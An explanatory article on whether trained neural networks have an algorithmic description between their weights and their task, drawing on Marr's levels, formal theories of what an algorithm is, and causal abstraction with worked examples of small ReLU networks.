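# Whether neural networks have an algorithmic explanation above their weights and matrix operations

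## A network's arithmetic and the question of a level above it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few other fixed operations. The input might encode a photograph, a chess position or a passage of text, and the output a label, a move or the next word. What a network does depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by. A toy network has a handful of weights, while the largest language models, the networks behind chatbots, have hundreds of billions.

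A neural network's substrate description is the full list of its weights and operations, which is enough to reproduce everything the network does. People who study networks usually also want an algorithmic description, which gives the steps and internal representations that lead from input to output without the details of how particular numbers implement them. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks have an algorithmic description, partly because they treat several different claims as one.

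### A network with six weights

Take two input numbers, $a$ and $b$. The network multiplies them by a matrix $W$, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by a second matrix $v$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Let $a=3$ and $b=5$. The first row of $W$ gives $1\cdot 3-1\cdot 5=-2$ and the second gives $-1\cdot 3+1\cdot 5=2$. Setting negatives to zero leaves 0 and 2, and the last multiplication gives $1\cdot 0+1\cdot 2=2$. Swapping the inputs swaps the two intermediate values, and the output is still 2.

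The middle operation, $\max\{0,z\}$, is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without it, the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix, in this case a row of zeros, and the output would be 0 for every input. In *Deep Learning*, a university lecture, Schmidt-Thieme uses a network of the same shape, with added constants, for XOR ("exclusive or"), a standard teaching problem in which the output should be 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they match. The six weights above also solve that problem. Larger networks repeat the pattern with bigger matrices and many more layers. Language models add a step called attention, which carries information from earlier parts of a text to later ones.

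### What people write and what training finds

A person can choose six weights by hand, but a computer has to search for the weights of a much bigger network, and the search can fail even when a solution exists. *Breaking Through*, a course chapter on multi-layer networks, points out that in 1969 people could design a network for XOR by hand but had no broadly effective method of training one.

The method in use today, gradient descent, starts from random weights, measures the error on examples, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the six-weight network is right except that its last weight is 0.9. On the input (0, 1) it outputs 0.9 where the correct answer is 1, a squared error of 0.01. The slope of that error with respect to the last weight is $2\times(0.9-1)\times 1=-0.2$, so increasing the weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the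 rule raises the weight by 0.02, to 0.92. It adjusts the other weights the same way, then moves on to more examples. For a language model, the examples come from huge collections of text, and the error measures how badly the network predicted the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes this stage and the later ones, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters prefer.

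A neural network's "algorithm" could mean either the learning algorithm or whatever procedure the trained weights carry out. People wrote the learning algorithm, and nothing in it mentions subtraction, distance or XOR. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, writing that people define the training objective explicitly, while the model acquires its algorithms and representations in training.

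A network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and operations, doesn't settle the question either. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger et al., 2026) distinguishes the template that an architecture follows under any weights from the algorithm that a particular set of weights implements. Engineers can build a network whose starting weights carry out a known algorithm exactly, but ordinary training may move it to weights with no clear relation to that algorithm.

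### Marr's three levels

An ordinary chess program written by a person might examine every line of play three moves ahead, score each resulting position by adding up the values of the pieces, and play the move that leads to the best score it can force. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, proposed in 1982 that fully understanding any information-processing system requires answering three questions, now known as Marr's levels.

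The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The program maps a position to a move, and the rules of chess determine which moves count as good. The algorithmic level describes how the program represents the board and gets from the board to a move, using the three-move search and the piece count. The implementation level describes the machinery, here the compiled instructions and the processor that runs them.

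If an opponent sets a trap that captures the program's queen on the fourth move, "it picks moves that help to win" gives no reason to expect the program to fall for it. The compiled instructions determine the outcome, but the obvious way to find it is to run them on that position, which gives the answer for that position only. "It searches three moves ahead" predicts trouble with a whole class of traps, including ones nobody has tried, on any computer that runs the program. We can also see from it which number to change.

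Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) make this point in general terms in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*. If there were no patterns of organisation that produce the same result across different implementations, investigators would have to write equations for every part of each mechanism, simulate the whole, and offer the simulation as the explanation. In their example of such a pattern, from cell biology, two components that suppress each other can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and turns off only once the signal has dropped much lower. This holds for a broad range of parameter values, whatever the two components are.

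The top level has some predictive power of its own. Ku and colleagues describe researchers who predicted, from the next-token objective alone, that language models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The prediction covers where the errors fall, but not how the model counts.

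An algorithmic-level claim about a language model's grammar might be that the model first locates the subject of a sentence, then identifies whether it is singular or plural, then picks the matching form of the verb (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). The corresponding top-level claim is that the model completes sentences grammatically, and the bottom-level claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number.

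A network's arithmetic is a little awkward to place in this scheme because it is distinct from the hardware, since the same weights can run on different processors. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had an earlier version with four levels. The additional level, between algorithm and hardware, concerned the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and matrix multiplication with specific weights fits there quite well. Most writers on networks use the three-level version and count the arithmetic as implementation. Keller and Eisenmann, though, call the series of matrix multiplications an algorithm, and whether that is correct depends on how one defines the word. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, regard that answer as possible but trivial, because without some interpretation of the network, one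 can only point to its internal numbers as "the representations" and to the whole calculation as "the algorithm".

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the suggestion that anything important is missing. They argue that people know the structure of these systems because people designed and built them, and that people also know what the systems are for and what function they are meant to approximate. They add that all computational systems behave in ways people cannot predict or control, yet experts still understand them. This knowledge covers Marr's computational and implementational levels, but not the algorithmic level between them. Keller and Eisenmann accept much the same list and still find the procedure behind a network's decisions hard to understand. The two sides differ less over the facts about networks than over whether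 there is an algorithmic level left to know and whether "understanding" requires it.

### The trace and the length of a description

A network's output can always be explained by its trace, the step-by-step record of every number the network computes on one input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation". For the six-weight network on the input (3, 5), the trace runs −2 and 2, then 0 and 2, then 2. The trace is exact and amounts to a formal proof that the output for (3, 5) is 2.

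You need a new trace for (5, 3), and the traces of large networks are very long. If a network has 100 billion weights and uses each one once, a single input takes 100 billion multiplications, and reading them at one per second would take more than 3,000 years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that such explanations are always available but typically neither concise nor illuminating. The question is therefore whether a better explanation exists.

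A better explanation is partly a shorter one, and we can measure its length by the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use an idealised pendulum as their example. Recording its position a hundred times a second for an hour gives 360,000 numbers, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce them all. A recording of pure noise has no description much shorter than the list itself. A network's weights before training are similar. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) notes that they are random, so they have no structure that a shorter description could exploit.

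The phrase "in a fixed language" matters because an expression's length depends on the notation available. At 16 bits per weight, the six weights above take 96 bits. The expression $|a-b|$, which gives the same output for every pair of inputs, has five characters and takes 40 bits at 8 bits each. In a language without signs for subtraction and absolute value, those operations would have to be defined first, and for a network this small the definitions could cancel the saving.

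A short explanation can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the document inside it and harder to read. They expect an explanation that a person could follow to be in some human-readable form and to grow in length more slowly than the number of weights. If its length grew with the square root of that number, for instance, a network with a hundred times as many weights would need an explanation only ten times as long. They add that the length should not depend on the number of inputs, which rules out listing a trace for each input.

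### Four separate claims

"The network has an algorithmic explanation" can mean any of the following, and evidence for one may do little for the others.

1. A description exists: the network's internal numbers line up with the steps of some procedure. In the six-weight network, the first middle number after the ReLU is the amount by which $a$ exceeds $b$ (zero if it doesn't), the second is the amount by which $b$ exceeds $a$, and the output is their sum, the distance between the two inputs.

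2. The description is short, meaning much shorter than the list of weights. Imagine a network that has memorised random labels for a million pictures. "Look the picture up in a table" describes what it does, but the table has a million entries. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) puts the weight of the question here: one might already call a network's matrices an algorithm, so the interesting property is having a succinct one. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued that networks trained on rich tasks may have no compact description at all.

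3. The description is unique. Feed the six-weight network only zeros and ones, and two accounts fit every number in it. One is arithmetic: find the distance between the inputs. The other is logic: the first middle number means "$a$ and not $b$", the second means "$b$ and not $a$", and the output means "one or the other". Only inputs such as 3 and 5 tell the two apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ideal explanation in terms of a network's own learned structures is unique.

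4. People can find the description and follow it. In one case from *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the AI model Astra had to work out after how many steps each output of a small network with six internal counters would repeat. The answer could exceed ten trillion, and the one run that the rules allowed showed 1,024 steps. Astra solved all 20 versions with modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, and never ran the network. There, a description was both findable and easy for a person to follow. Neither is guaranteed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that finding an explanation could be very expensive even where one exists, and that a network might rely on "alien concepts" that no translation makes intelligible to humans. Their conjecture that everything important in such systems is humanly understandable comes without an argument for its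 truth, which they leave to later work.

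## What an algorithm is, and whether the weights already count as one

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. That definition is enough for most purposes, but it causes a problem with neural networks. Multiplying by one matrix and then by another is also a step-by-step procedure, so every network would have an algorithm simply by having weights. Stricter definitions exist, but the logician Yiannis Moschovakis (2021) notes in *Elementary recursive algorithms* that mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists have not settled on any of them.

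### Two versions of Euclid's algorithm

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers $x$ and $y$, the largest number that divides both. One version subtracts $y$ from $x$ until $x$ is smaller than $y$, swaps the two numbers, and repeats these steps until $y$ is zero. Starting from (30, 12), $x$ drops to 18 and then to 6, and the swap gives (12, 6). Then $x$ drops to 6 and to 0, and the swap gives (6, 0). Since $y$ is now zero, the answer is $x$, which is 6.

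The other version replaces $x$ with $y$, and $y$ with the remainder of $x$ divided by $y$. Since 30 divided by 12 leaves 6, and 12 divided by 6 leaves 0, it goes straight from (30, 12) to (12, 6) to (6, 0).

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, think reasonable people can disagree about whether the subtraction and remainder versions of Euclid's algorithm are the same algorithm. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who has learned to subtract but not to divide can carry it out. But most mathematicians would call either one "the Euclidean algorithm", and they usually describe it as the remainder version, although Euclid gave the subtraction version. The name also covers a variant that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Starting from (30, 11), the usual remainders are 8, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The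 variant produces 3, 1 and 0, starting with 3 because the nearest multiple of 11 to 30 is 33.

### Three formal definitions

In 2000, the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich defined sequential algorithms by a set of postulates. A sequential algorithm has a set of possible states, some of them starting states, and a rule that takes each state to the next. Each step depends on only a limited part of the state, and the limit doesn't grow with the input. Gurevich proved that every such algorithm matches, step for step, some abstract state machine, a program made of assignments such as "set $x$ to $y$", performed together or under a condition. Gurevich writes in *The Sequential ASM Thesis* that this holds at any level of abstraction, so one machine can take a remainder in a single step while another finds it by subtracting over many steps. People now also speak of probabilistic and quantum algorithms,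 and in *Basic interactive algorithms* Gurevich (2025) prefers the name "basic algorithm" for the original notion.

This definition ignores whatever happens inside a step. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no questions, of which any one run needs only six. One program follows the tree, while another looks up all 63 answers and finds the matching line in a table with $2^{63}$ lines. If each does its work in one step, they count as the same algorithm, and anyone who cares about the difference has to rewrite both programs to record which answers they used. For a neural network, a step could be one multiplication, one layer, or the whole passage from input to output. The postulates allow any of these, so whoever writes the description has to choose.

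In *What Is an Algorithm?*, Moschovakis argues that algorithms are recursive definitions and that machines only model their implementations. Mergesort, for example, sorts a list by splitting it in two, mergesorting each part, and merging the results. This definition uses itself, and it doesn't specify which part to sort first. A machine has to sort the parts in some order and keep track of the unfinished ones, but those details don't seem to belong to mergesort. Moschovakis represents a recursive definition by a recursor, a tuple of functionals (functions that can take other functions as inputs). *On defining "algorithm"* counts two algorithms as equal if their recursors are naturally isomorphic, meaning roughly that the parts of one definition correspond to the parts of the other.

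Both approaches have drawn criticism. Börger and Schewe (2020), in *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms*, note that Gurevich's sequential theory doesn't cover recursive algorithms such as mergesort. Gurevich (2016), in *What is an algorithm?*, quotes a description of Moschovakis's notion of an algorithm as wide enough to admit "non-implementable" algorithms.

Thomas Seiller offers a third definition in *Mathematical Informatics*, partly because neither of the others gives a satisfactory account of how an algorithm relates to the programs that implement it. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph. Its points are control states, including a start and an end, and each arrow between them carries the name of an operation on an abstract data structure, meaning a set of values and the operations allowed on them. In the remainder version of Euclid's algorithm, one arrow leads from the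 start to the end and is open only when $y$ is zero. Another leads from the start to a third state and is open only when $y$ is not zero. From there, an arrow that takes the remainder leads back to the start. The graph doesn't specify how the numbers are stored, so a machine could write 5 as five marks in a row or as the binary number 101.

A program is a graph too, but its arrows are labelled with the primitive instructions of a particular machine, such as "move right" or "write 1". The program implements the algorithm if you can build it by replacing each of the algorithm's arrows with a small program that performs the operation named on that arrow. Seiller calls this glueing. Euclid's method works on polynomials as well as numbers, so Seiller allows the data structure to consist of axioms alone, which lets one graph cover both. Accounts of implementation in trained networks usually rely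 on causal tests instead of glueing. These tests change an internal value and follow the effects.

### An ordering by detail

Any program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way of computing a remainder. But a program for the remainder version doesn't always implement the subtraction version, since it can compute remainders by long division. So the two versions are different algorithms, even though one program can implement both. Seiller concludes that implementation orders algorithms from more specific to more general, and that one program implements many of them.

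The six-weight network, which outputs the distance between two numbers, is an example. "Output $|a-b|$" is a very general algorithm. "Find how far $a$ exceeds $b$ and how far $b$ exceeds $a$, counting negative results as zero, and add the two" is more specific. "Multiply by $W$, replace negatives with zero, multiply by $v$" is more specific still. The network implements all three. Someone who asks which algorithm a network uses may therefore get several correct answers that differ only in detail.

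A more familiar idea is to sort programs into classes, with each class expressing one algorithm. Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2006) defines algorithms as classes of programs that are "essentially the same", but that phrase is hard to define. Doubrovinski's *A metric on programs computing the same function* (2025) explains why the two obvious definitions fail. If programs are the same whenever they compute the same function, then a fast method for finding the shortest way to connect a set of points is the same algorithm as trying every possibility. If programs must match letter for letter, then adding a comment produces a new algorithm.

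Blass and colleagues argue that no relation between these extremes works. To group programs into classes, a relation must make A equivalent to C whenever A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C. In their example, you put 1,000 exam papers in alphabetical order by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time where they belong, and then merging the piles in pairs. Doubling the size of the small piles hardly seems to change the method. But with at most two papers in each pile, the method is mergesort. After nine doublings, all the papers fit in one pile and there is nothing to merge, so the method is insertion sort, which textbooks treat as a different algorithm.

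Even one person's judgment of whether two methods are the same algorithm can change with the purpose. Suppose one program passes a long string of text to another. You can store the whole string, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it. Storing the string takes more memory but less time. Blass and colleagues point out that someone with strict limits on memory or time would treat these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of both might call the difference an implementation detail.

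Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. One program is turned into another by a chain of rewriting procedures, each of which must preserve the behaviour of every program it could be applied to. Each chain is scored by the complexity of its most complicated procedure, and the distance is the lowest score of any chain. This is useful for building large programs because replacing a subroutine with an equivalent one moves the whole program by at most the distance between the two subroutines, plus a constant. But because only the most complicated procedure counts, the number of steps doesn't affect the distance. If each step from mergesort to insertion sort is small, the two programs are close, contrary to the intuition that they are far apart. Doubrovinski also proves that no procedure can estimate these distances in general, even one that could tell which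 programs eventually stop.

These results are less of a problem for the search for algorithms in networks than they might seem. If implementation is defined exactly, there can be a definite answer to whether a network implements a particular procedure, even though there may be none to whether its algorithm is the same as the textbook's.

### The matrices as an algorithm

A list of matrices easily meets the formal criteria for an algorithm. The six-weight network can be drawn as four points in a row, joined by arrows labelled "multiply by $W$", "replace negatives with zero" and "multiply by $v$". The data structure is lists of numbers with those operations. The drawing is a finite graph with labelled arrows, so it is an algorithm in Seiller's sense. The network also satisfies Gurevich's postulates, since a fixed network does a fixed amount of work per input. The same construction works for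 bigger networks, with a bigger graph.

Seiller accepts this but still doesn't count the result as an informative algorithm. In Seiller's framework, algorithms and programs have almost the same mathematical form, so the difference between them must lie partly in their role. People use algorithms to describe computations to each other in a way they can understand, and a complete list of matrices doesn't help them do that. Seiller keeps the definition and adds a property, succinctness, which requires the algorithm to be much smaller than the program. By a counting argument, most large programs have no algorithm that small.

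Intelligibility and size are different requirements, and only size has an exact definition here. A succinct algorithm could be as unreadable as a zip file, and then it would not serve the purpose Seiller wants algorithms for. The size of an algorithm also has to include the definitions of its operations, because Seiller puts no limit on which operations a data structure may contain. Otherwise, any network could be written as an algorithm with one arrow by adding "do what this network does" to the data structure as a single operation. Defining "multiply by $W$" takes the whole of $W$, while defining a remainder or an absolute value takes a line or two, however large the program is.

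There is still a case for counting the weights as an algorithm. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the inner workings of language models, compares them to a compiled program. Both are finite descriptions that cover a huge number of inputs, whereas a trace covers only one. Compiled operating systems are also very large, yet people often understand them eventually.

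But a compiled program, unlike a trained network, usually started as source code that somebody wrote. Even then, it may be impossible to recover the original algorithm from the compiled program. Blass and colleagues imagine programming both versions of Euclid's algorithm on a very simple machine that stores numbers as rows of marks. The natural way to take a remainder on such a machine is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can turn into the same machine program, with nothing in it to show which version the programmer had in mind.

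### Known mechanism, known function, unknown data

Guest and colleagues argue that people already understand neural networks because they built them for a known purpose. A single unit does roughly the same mathematics as logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Experts understand logistic regression, so Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are hundreds or thousands of units. They think the part people don't understand is "the data compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly, inside the model". They compare networks to databases, which people can understand without knowing everything in them, and suspect that talk of mysterious machines mainly helps to sell AI.

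But the data alone doesn't determine the algorithm in Marr's sense. Suppose two chess databases hold the same positions and results. One answers only when it finds the position in its records. The other, given an unfamiliar position, tries every line of play two moves deep and checks whether any reaches a position in its records. They have the same purpose and data, but they behave differently on every new position. With an ordinary database, we can read the query program separately from the records. In a trained network, the same weights hold both the stored information and the procedure for using it, so we can't tell from the training data alone how the network uses that data.

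The comparison with logistic regression fails for a similar reason. A single unit can't compute XOR. It scores each input pair by adding weighted inputs and a constant, so the scores of (0, 1) and (1, 0) always have the same total as the scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1). This means (0, 1) and (1, 0) can't both score above a threshold while the other two pairs score below it. A few units together can compute XOR, but someone who understood each unit perfectly would still have to find out which part of the computation each one does.

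A network can solve the same task in more than one way. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes an experiment by Jarvis and colleagues that adds a third input to XOR. The third input gives away the answer, but the gap between its two values may be large or small. When the gap is large, a small ReLU network learns to read the answer from the third input, and its middle layer represents the four cases with two neurons. When the gap is small, the network uses four neurons, one for each case, and solves the problem as XOR. Both methods would work with either gap, so finding out which one a network has learned requires looking at its neurons, where the difference is clear, as well as the architecture and task description.

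Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. "Understanding" can mean knowing how something was built and what it is for, and in that sense people do understand networks. "Stored data" can include the way a network compresses the data, in which case saying that the stored data is unknown comes close to saying that the algorithm is unknown. For example, a network that judges chess positions by adding up the values of the pieces has compressed its training games, very lossily, into a procedure.

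The remaining question is whether a description between the arithmetic and the task can predict what a network will do on untried inputs. The answer doesn't depend on how we define "understanding". Pointing out this middle level doesn't show that anything interesting occupies it, since a network that had only memorised its examples would have one too. Large enough networks can in principle carry out any algorithm, but that doesn't show what they learn in training.

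### Weights are abstract too

Weights are lower-level than an algorithm, but they are still abstractions from what happens on a chip. The chip holds patterns of electrical states that engineers have agreed to read as numbers. The arithmetic is idealised too. A common 16-bit format cannot represent 2049, so 2048 + 1 gives 2048. Adding 1 to 2048 twice therefore gives 2048, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding 2048 gives 2050. Two chips that add in a different order can get different outputs from the same weights, so a list of weights and operations is exact only if it also specifies the order and the rounding.

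Sometimes the layer below matters much more. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the resulting circuit were essential even though they were not connected to the path from input to output. They affected their neighbours electromagnetically, which a digital wiring diagram does not show.

We can therefore define a substrate only relative to what it implements. It is the environment in which a system runs, and people working on the system usually take it for granted. Someone who studies what a network represents takes the architecture and weights as given. An engineer who writes matrix multiplication code takes the chip as given, and the chip's designer relies on the physics of silicon. What the weights compute also depends on the architecture, since the same numbers would compute something else in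 a different one.

If substrates are relative, three levels may be too few, or the wrong ones. The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, calls Marr's scheme arbitrary and incomplete. Recurrent neural networks, which feed their internal state back in at each step, could belong to any of the three levels, depending on how one frames the problem. Rival schemes have two, four or seven levels. Pillow also thinks Marr favoured the computational level too heavily. Methods that learn from large datasets have overtaken Marr's own work on vision, which started from an analysis of the problem.

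That record counts against Marr's advice on where to start, but not against the existence of an algorithmic level. The number of levels doesn't matter much either, since Seiller's ordering allows any number of descriptions between the matrices and the task. Pillow's remaining criticism is more serious, and concerns Marr's claim that the levels are only loosely coupled, so that one can study an algorithm more or less independently of its implementation. This makes sense for digital computers, but Pillow doubts that it applies to brains, and notes that in deep learning the architecture and learning rule are often fundamental to what a network can do. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who says that if "the connection is the computation", Marr must be wrong.

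Close coupling doesn't rule out an algorithm, because lower-level details can matter in different ways. Whittington and Dorrell distinguish details that constrain which algorithms a system can use from details that merely serve whatever algorithm it has. A computer won't work unless its silicon is treated with small amounts of other elements, but this doesn't restrict which algorithms it can run, whereas finite memory does. They argue that surprisingly few details constrain the algorithm in brains, though they admit this is far from proven. In artificial networks, architecture is one detail that constrains the algorithm. On the same memory tasks, recurrent networks learned to keep items in separate slots, while recurrent networks with an external memory learned to track their position in the sequence.

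## When a network implements an algorithm: causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model of a system is faithful to a more detailed one. Under this theory, a neural network implements an algorithm if the algorithm correctly predicts the effects of changing the network's internal values. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends this as a general account of implementation, for brains as well as artificial networks.

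Causal abstraction requires changing values inside a network because watching it run isn't enough to show that it implements an algorithm. A value can match a step of the algorithm on every input and still have no effect on the output, just as a car's speedometer tracks the speed but doesn't move the car.

### Causal models and interventions

Psychologists use a task with two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, pigeons have not managed it, and some researchers argued that neural networks would not generalise correctly on it. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair matches, and then whether those two results are the same.

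We turn this algorithm into a causal model by listing its variables and giving each one a function that sets its value from other variables. Let the objects be zeros and ones, and call the inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1=A_2$ and 0 otherwise. $B_2$ is defined the same way for $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the answer $C$ is 1 if $B_1=B_2$ and 0 otherwise.

An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and lets everything else run as usual. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), $B_1$ is 1, $B_2$ is 0 and the answer is 0. If we hold $B_2$ at 1, the answer becomes 1, even though the last two entries still differ. In an interchange intervention, the fixed value comes from a run on a different input. The input being processed is the base, and the one that supplies the value is the source.

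A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are its neurons, and each neuron's function is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. So whether a network implements an algorithm depends on how the two causal models are related.

### Exact transformation

We need two translations to compare the models. One, written $\tau$, turns the network's values into the algorithm's values. The other, written $\omega$, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

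$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network ("low-level") after the intervention, $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm ("high-level") after the translated intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it.

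The interventions also have to be modular. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice must leave only the second value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that operations on parts of a variable can meet these conditions. If a variable holds the number 347, changing its tens digit to 9 and its units digit to 2 gives 392 in either order, so the digits behave like separate variables even though the model stores only one number.

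### Constructive abstraction in a four-input network

Exact transformation is very general. Constructive abstraction is a special case in which each of the algorithm's variables has its own, non-overlapping group of neurons. A map computes each variable's value from its group, and any remaining neurons correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's example is a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. Call the neurons of the first hidden layer $p_1$ to $p_4$, those of the second $q_1$ to $q_4$, and the output $Y$. The network's weights then amount to these steps:

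$$p_1=\max\{0,x_1-x_2\},\quad p_2=\max\{0,x_2-x_1\},\quad p_3=\max\{0,x_3-x_4\},\quad p_4=\max\{0,x_4-x_3\}$$

$$q_1=\max\{0,p_1+p_2-p_3-p_4\},\quad q_2=\max\{0,p_3+p_4-p_1-p_2\},\quad q_3=p_1+p_2,\quad q_4=p_3+p_4$$

$$Y=\max\{0,\ q_1+q_2-0.99q_3-0.99q_4\}$$

The first hidden layer is that of the six-weight network, used twice, so $p_1+p_2$ is the distance $u=|x_1-x_2|$ and $p_3+p_4$ is the distance $v=|x_3-x_4|$. The second hidden layer holds $u-v$ and $v-u$, with negatives set to zero, followed by $u$ and $v$ themselves. The output is therefore

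$$Y=\max\{0,\ |u-v|-0.99(u+v)\}$$

The translation sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first two hidden neurons have equal values, which happens on real inputs only when both are zero. It sets $B_2$ from the next two neurons in the same way, and sets the answer to "yes" if $Y$ is zero and "no" if $Y$ is positive. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

The table shows two ordinary runs and one interchange intervention.

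| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01, "no" | $B_1=1$, $B_2=0$, $C=0$ |
| Source: (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, "no" | $B_1=0$, $B_2=1$, $C=0$ |
| Base with $B_1$ from the source | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, "yes" | $B_1=0$, $B_2=0$, $C=1$ |

On the base input, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $u=0$ and $v=1$. The output is $1-0.99=0.01$, which means "no", as the algorithm predicts.

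For the intervention, we run the network on the base again but give the first two hidden neurons the values they had on the source, 0 and 1. Now $u$ and $v$ are both 1, and $|1-1|-0.99\times 2=-1.98$, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the network outputs "yes". The algorithm predicts this, because copying $B_1$ from the source makes both pairs count as mismatched. The prediction isn't trivial, since the network outputs "no" on both the base and the source.

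With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for each variable, but we don't have to try them all, because every interchange leaves $u$ and $v$ at 0 or 1. The output is 0 if they are equal and 0.01 if they differ, so the algorithm is right every time. The minus signs in front of 0.99 are essential because with plus signs, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer "no".

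The match covers only hidden values that some input can produce. If we set the first two hidden neurons to 5 by hand, the map would translate them as "the first pair matches" because they are equal, but the rest of the network adds them and behaves as if the inputs were 10 apart. The theory leaves the map undefined for values that no input can produce, so we can't use the algorithm to predict what the network does with them.

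The interchange test can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers, which an input-output test can't do. Suppose a different algorithm compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether those two results match. On zeros and ones it gives the same answers as the original algorithm, because both say "yes" exactly when the number of ones is even. But the network doesn't implement it with any grouping of its hidden neurons. The first and third inputs match in (0, 0, 0, 0) but not in (0, 0, 1, 1), and both cases set the whole first hidden layer to zero, so no group of hidden neurons can encode whether the first and third inputs match.

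In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that any such grouping can be broken down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. In this network, we ignore the second hidden layer, merge the neurons of the first into two pairs, and merge each pair's possible values into "same" and "different". Satisfying the intervention condition ensures that these operations haven't discarded anything the algorithm depends on.

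### Re-describing the network first

People designed that network to be tidy. Training usually spreads information across neurons, so each neuron helps represent several variables and no grouping of neurons works.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that answers "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons are

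$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and it answers "yes" if $h_1+h_2$ is greater than 1.8. The algorithm to test has one variable for each input and says "yes" if both are 1. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying the first variable from the source should turn the answer into "yes". If we match that variable to $h_1$, the copied value is 0.60, $h_2$ stays at 0.94, and the total is 1.54. The network still says "no", so the match fails.

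But the hidden layer is the input turned by 20 degrees. If we turn the axes back, the two new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. We copy the first new coordinate from the source, turn the axes forward again, and let the network finish. With the network unchanged, the total is now 1.88 and the answer is "yes", so the mistake was in our original choice of coordinates.

A re-description like this is called a translation, and it must be reversible so that it neither adds nor loses information. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the re-described network. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues define implementation this way, relative to a chosen class of translations, such as rotations.

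Another of their examples shows that the choice of class matters. One possible circuit for the two-pairs task computes the answer $D_2$ from all four inputs in a single step. It also records in $D_1$ whether the first pair matches, but never uses $D_1$. Suppose we re-describe the circuit with a new variable that is 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. This variable is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so the re-described circuit looks like the original algorithm, with both $B_1$ and $B_2$. But the interventions become strange. To "set $B_1$ to 0", we have to hold $D_1$ at 0 and rewire $D_2$ to compute whether the second pair differs.

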